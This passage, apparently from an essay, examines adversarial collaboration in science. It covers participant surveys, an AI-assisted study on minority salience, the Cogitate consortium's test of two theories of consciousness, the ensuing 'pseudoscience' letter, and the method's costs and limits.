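Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, have become the method's main advocates. In *Keep your enemies close*, Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue that behavioural scientists have great freedom in choosing how to measure what their theories describe. A researcher who registers a plan in advance can't change the analysis later, but can still register a measure that the theory is bound to pass. An opponent has every reason to object to such a measure. One scholar who had taken part in a collaboration said that having to justify each choice to the other team exposed choices that team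 might see as arbitrary.

Few researchers have tried adversarial collaboration. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, list 17 publications from 1988 to 2024, or about one every two years, plus one attempt that ended in separate papers. They searched mainly in 2022, so they missed later projects, and they probably also missed some that didn't use the name. Clark, the psychologist Lee Jussim and two co-authors have listed 60 debates that would benefit from such a collaboration, according to Jussim's post *Adversarial Collaborations*.

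Isch and colleagues wrote to all 87 people involved in the 18 projects, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, answered a survey or gave an interview. Most found the collaboration harder than their other projects, and most rated its quality higher. The most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none. Arbiters may have helped. Some paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side in separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

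About 34% of respondents said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Five thought their opponents had not changed their views as much as the evidence required. No one said that the results favoured the other side.

That last answer is surprising, because if half the projects had favoured one side, and losers were as willing to answer as winners, about a quarter of the 26 respondents who weren't arbiters, or six or seven people, should have been on the losing side. Perhaps joint studies rarely favour either side, as the arbiters suggested when they said both were usually a bit right and a bit wrong. Losers may also avoid surveys, or may not think they lost. All 29 respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey can't show how often these projects collapse or how bitter the collapses are.

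Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, studied a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. They used language models to sort the competing claims, find the central disagreements and suggest experiments, which the researchers then refined. People overestimated the share, and did so more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw these results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers didn't repeat the process without AI, so it is unclear whether the AI helped.

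### A test of two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious collaboration so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast, which starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Proponents expect the network with the highest phi to be mostly at the back of the cortex.

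Lucia Melloni and others, who called themselves the Cogitate Consortium, began planning the test in 2018. Proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and the pass and fail criteria, but neutral laboratories collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), four months before announcing any results.

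*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results. The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few targets. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the first two groups, the researchers used a third of the data to settle the analysis and tested the predictions on the rest.

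| What the prediction was about | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person is seeing | Back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front: confirmed | Prefrontal cortex: confirmed for the kind of image, mostly not for which way it faced |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts: confirmed, but information about which way a face was turned soon faded | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears: only the first occurred |
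| Which areas synchronise | Sustained synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects: only brief synchrony | Brief synchrony between those areas and the prefrontal cortex: not on the agreed measure, though an exploratory one found some |

The missing second burst is the clearest failure for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, but the same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The failure of sustained synchrony is less clear, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

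The consortium declined to name a winner and let the proponents add their own interpretations. Proponents of integrated information theory said the results supported their claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They admitted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but thought the sparse electrodes were quite possibly to blame, or that they had predicted the wrong frequency range. They also objected that the researchers had loosened the agreed rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues say a stricter rule gave similar results. Proponents of the workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

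Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. He was about half right about the integrated information theorists, who accepted the failure but proposed changing only the frequency. They may be right about the electrodes. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further joint test in monkeys and mice, which Tononi helped plan.

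#### What the test could show

The researchers tested claims about brain regions because the mathematics behind both theories was hard to test. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could therefore revise their claims about the regions and keep the mathematics. Other theories also make some of the same predictions. For this reason, the psychologist Joel Snyder said the experiment was not a precise test of either theory, according to The New York Times (2025).

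Suppose, for example, that a reader gives a theory a 20% chance of being true, and that its prediction has a 90% chance of succeeding if the theory is true and 70% if it is false, because rival theories predict the same thing. Success raises the reader's probability only to 24%, while failure lowers it to about 8%. The consortium therefore had good reason to give more weight to failed predictions than to successful ones. But the calculation assumes that the prediction follows from the theory, and a theorist whose prediction has just failed will be tempted to deny that.

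### The pseudoscience letter

Melloni announced the results in June 2023, nearly two years before they appeared in *Nature*. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, refereed the manuscript for the journal and thought the project didn't meaningfully test the theories. He posted his review in August. In September, he and others published an open letter with 124 signatories, apparently prompted by the press coverage of the results.

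The letter is a public attack on a theory's standing. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes the letter's central claim, that until the theory as a whole is testable "the pseudoscience label should indeed apply". The signatories objected that the theory implies very simple systems, and on some interpretations even plants, may be conscious. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation. According to Academica, Lau hoped to reach young researchers and policy makers who might be swayed by the media.

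Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out the argument against integrated information theory at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*. To calculate phi for a brain, one would have to consider how every component, at every scale of space and time, constrains the brain's past and future. Nobody can do that, and researchers can calculate phi exactly only for idealised systems with a few units. The theory also implies that a simple grid of logic gates can be conscious while it is inactive. Klincewicz and colleagues compare this with saying that the grid has a soul, since its supposed consciousness has no observable effects. They worry that such a theory could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients or the treatment of AI systems.

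The point about testability is strong, and Ferrante and colleagues concede part of it. But if the predictions about brain regions don't follow from the core of the theory, as the signatories say, then the joint test didn't test that core, and the failed synchrony prediction doesn't count against it either.

The verdict came about 18 months before the full argument, which is the order Yudkowsky objected to in Omnizoid's essay. In the meantime people argued about the word "pseudoscience". *Daily Nous* reported the worry that policy makers would take it to apply to all research on consciousness. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, a critic of the theory felt forced to defend it, and feared a "consciousness winter" in which the whole subject lost respectability. Tononi and colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor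 and little fact". *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, added that the label revealed a crisis in the approach their critics favour. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field.

The letter's 124 signatures are hard to interpret. According to Nautilus, nearly half of those surveyed at the field's main conference had called the theory definitely or probably promising. The signatories also endorsed one text together, so their signatures are not 124 independent judgments. Anyone can check the argument about phi, regardless of how many people signed.

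Lau remarked that the joint test seemed to have had no effect on the theories, but there is no sign that his letter changed the proponents' minds either. The test took seven years, compared with a few months for the letter, but it gave readers specific failures on both sides that they can look up and weigh, including one for the theory that the letter did not attack.

### Where the procedure breaks down

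Opponents rarely change their minds, even when they have agreed on the test. Kahneman gives himself as an example. He publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after researchers failed to replicate many of the studies it relied on, including one about old age and walking speed. But he later could not think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

He thinks collaborations can work anyway, because everyone except the theorist eventually notices when a theory survives only through added excuses. The priming researchers never conceded, he says, but every graduate student now knows not to stake a career on their kind of study. Anil Seth, quoted in the *Times*, likewise hopes mainly that "other people may change their minds". No one has measured whether they do, for instance by comparing citations after joint studies with those after ordinary criticism.

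The procedure is also slow and expensive. Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, took six or seven years to write one paper on when to trust it, and they ran no experiments. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is spending $20 million on five collaborations about consciousness. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on human memory, warns that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. Answering criticism still takes work in a joint study, but the critic has to do as much of it as the author. That discourages careless critics, but it makes the method far too much work for pointing out a wrong sign in an equation.

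Both sides have to agree to take part. Two former friends who had attacked one of Kahneman's papers turned down his proposal, and one of them said that a controversy would be more interesting, though they later agreed to write a joint piece without experiments. Priming researchers ignored his suggestion that they replicate one another's studies, and he inferred that they lacked confidence in their results. Refusal is usually weak evidence of low confidence. If 30% of confident researchers and 10% of unconfident ones would accept such an invitation, a refusal raises the chance that a researcher is unconfident only from 50% to 56%, because most people in both groups would refuse.

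The two sides also need a disagreement that some result could settle. Hertwig and Kahneman could find one in how a few words in a question affected people's answers, but people who disagree about abortion because they weigh loyalty and hardship differently can't. People who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone could at best record their forecasts of nearer events.

Joint studies reveal little about how reliable a proponent is. The neutral laboratories spared readers from having to trust either side's data, so the result doesn't show how careful Tononi or Dehaene was in earlier papers. Someone who invents data, or suspects that a theory will fail, can decline to take part. Predictions written down in advance are a fairer sample of a person's judgment than errors a critic has picked out, but three predictions are too few to show how often that person is right.
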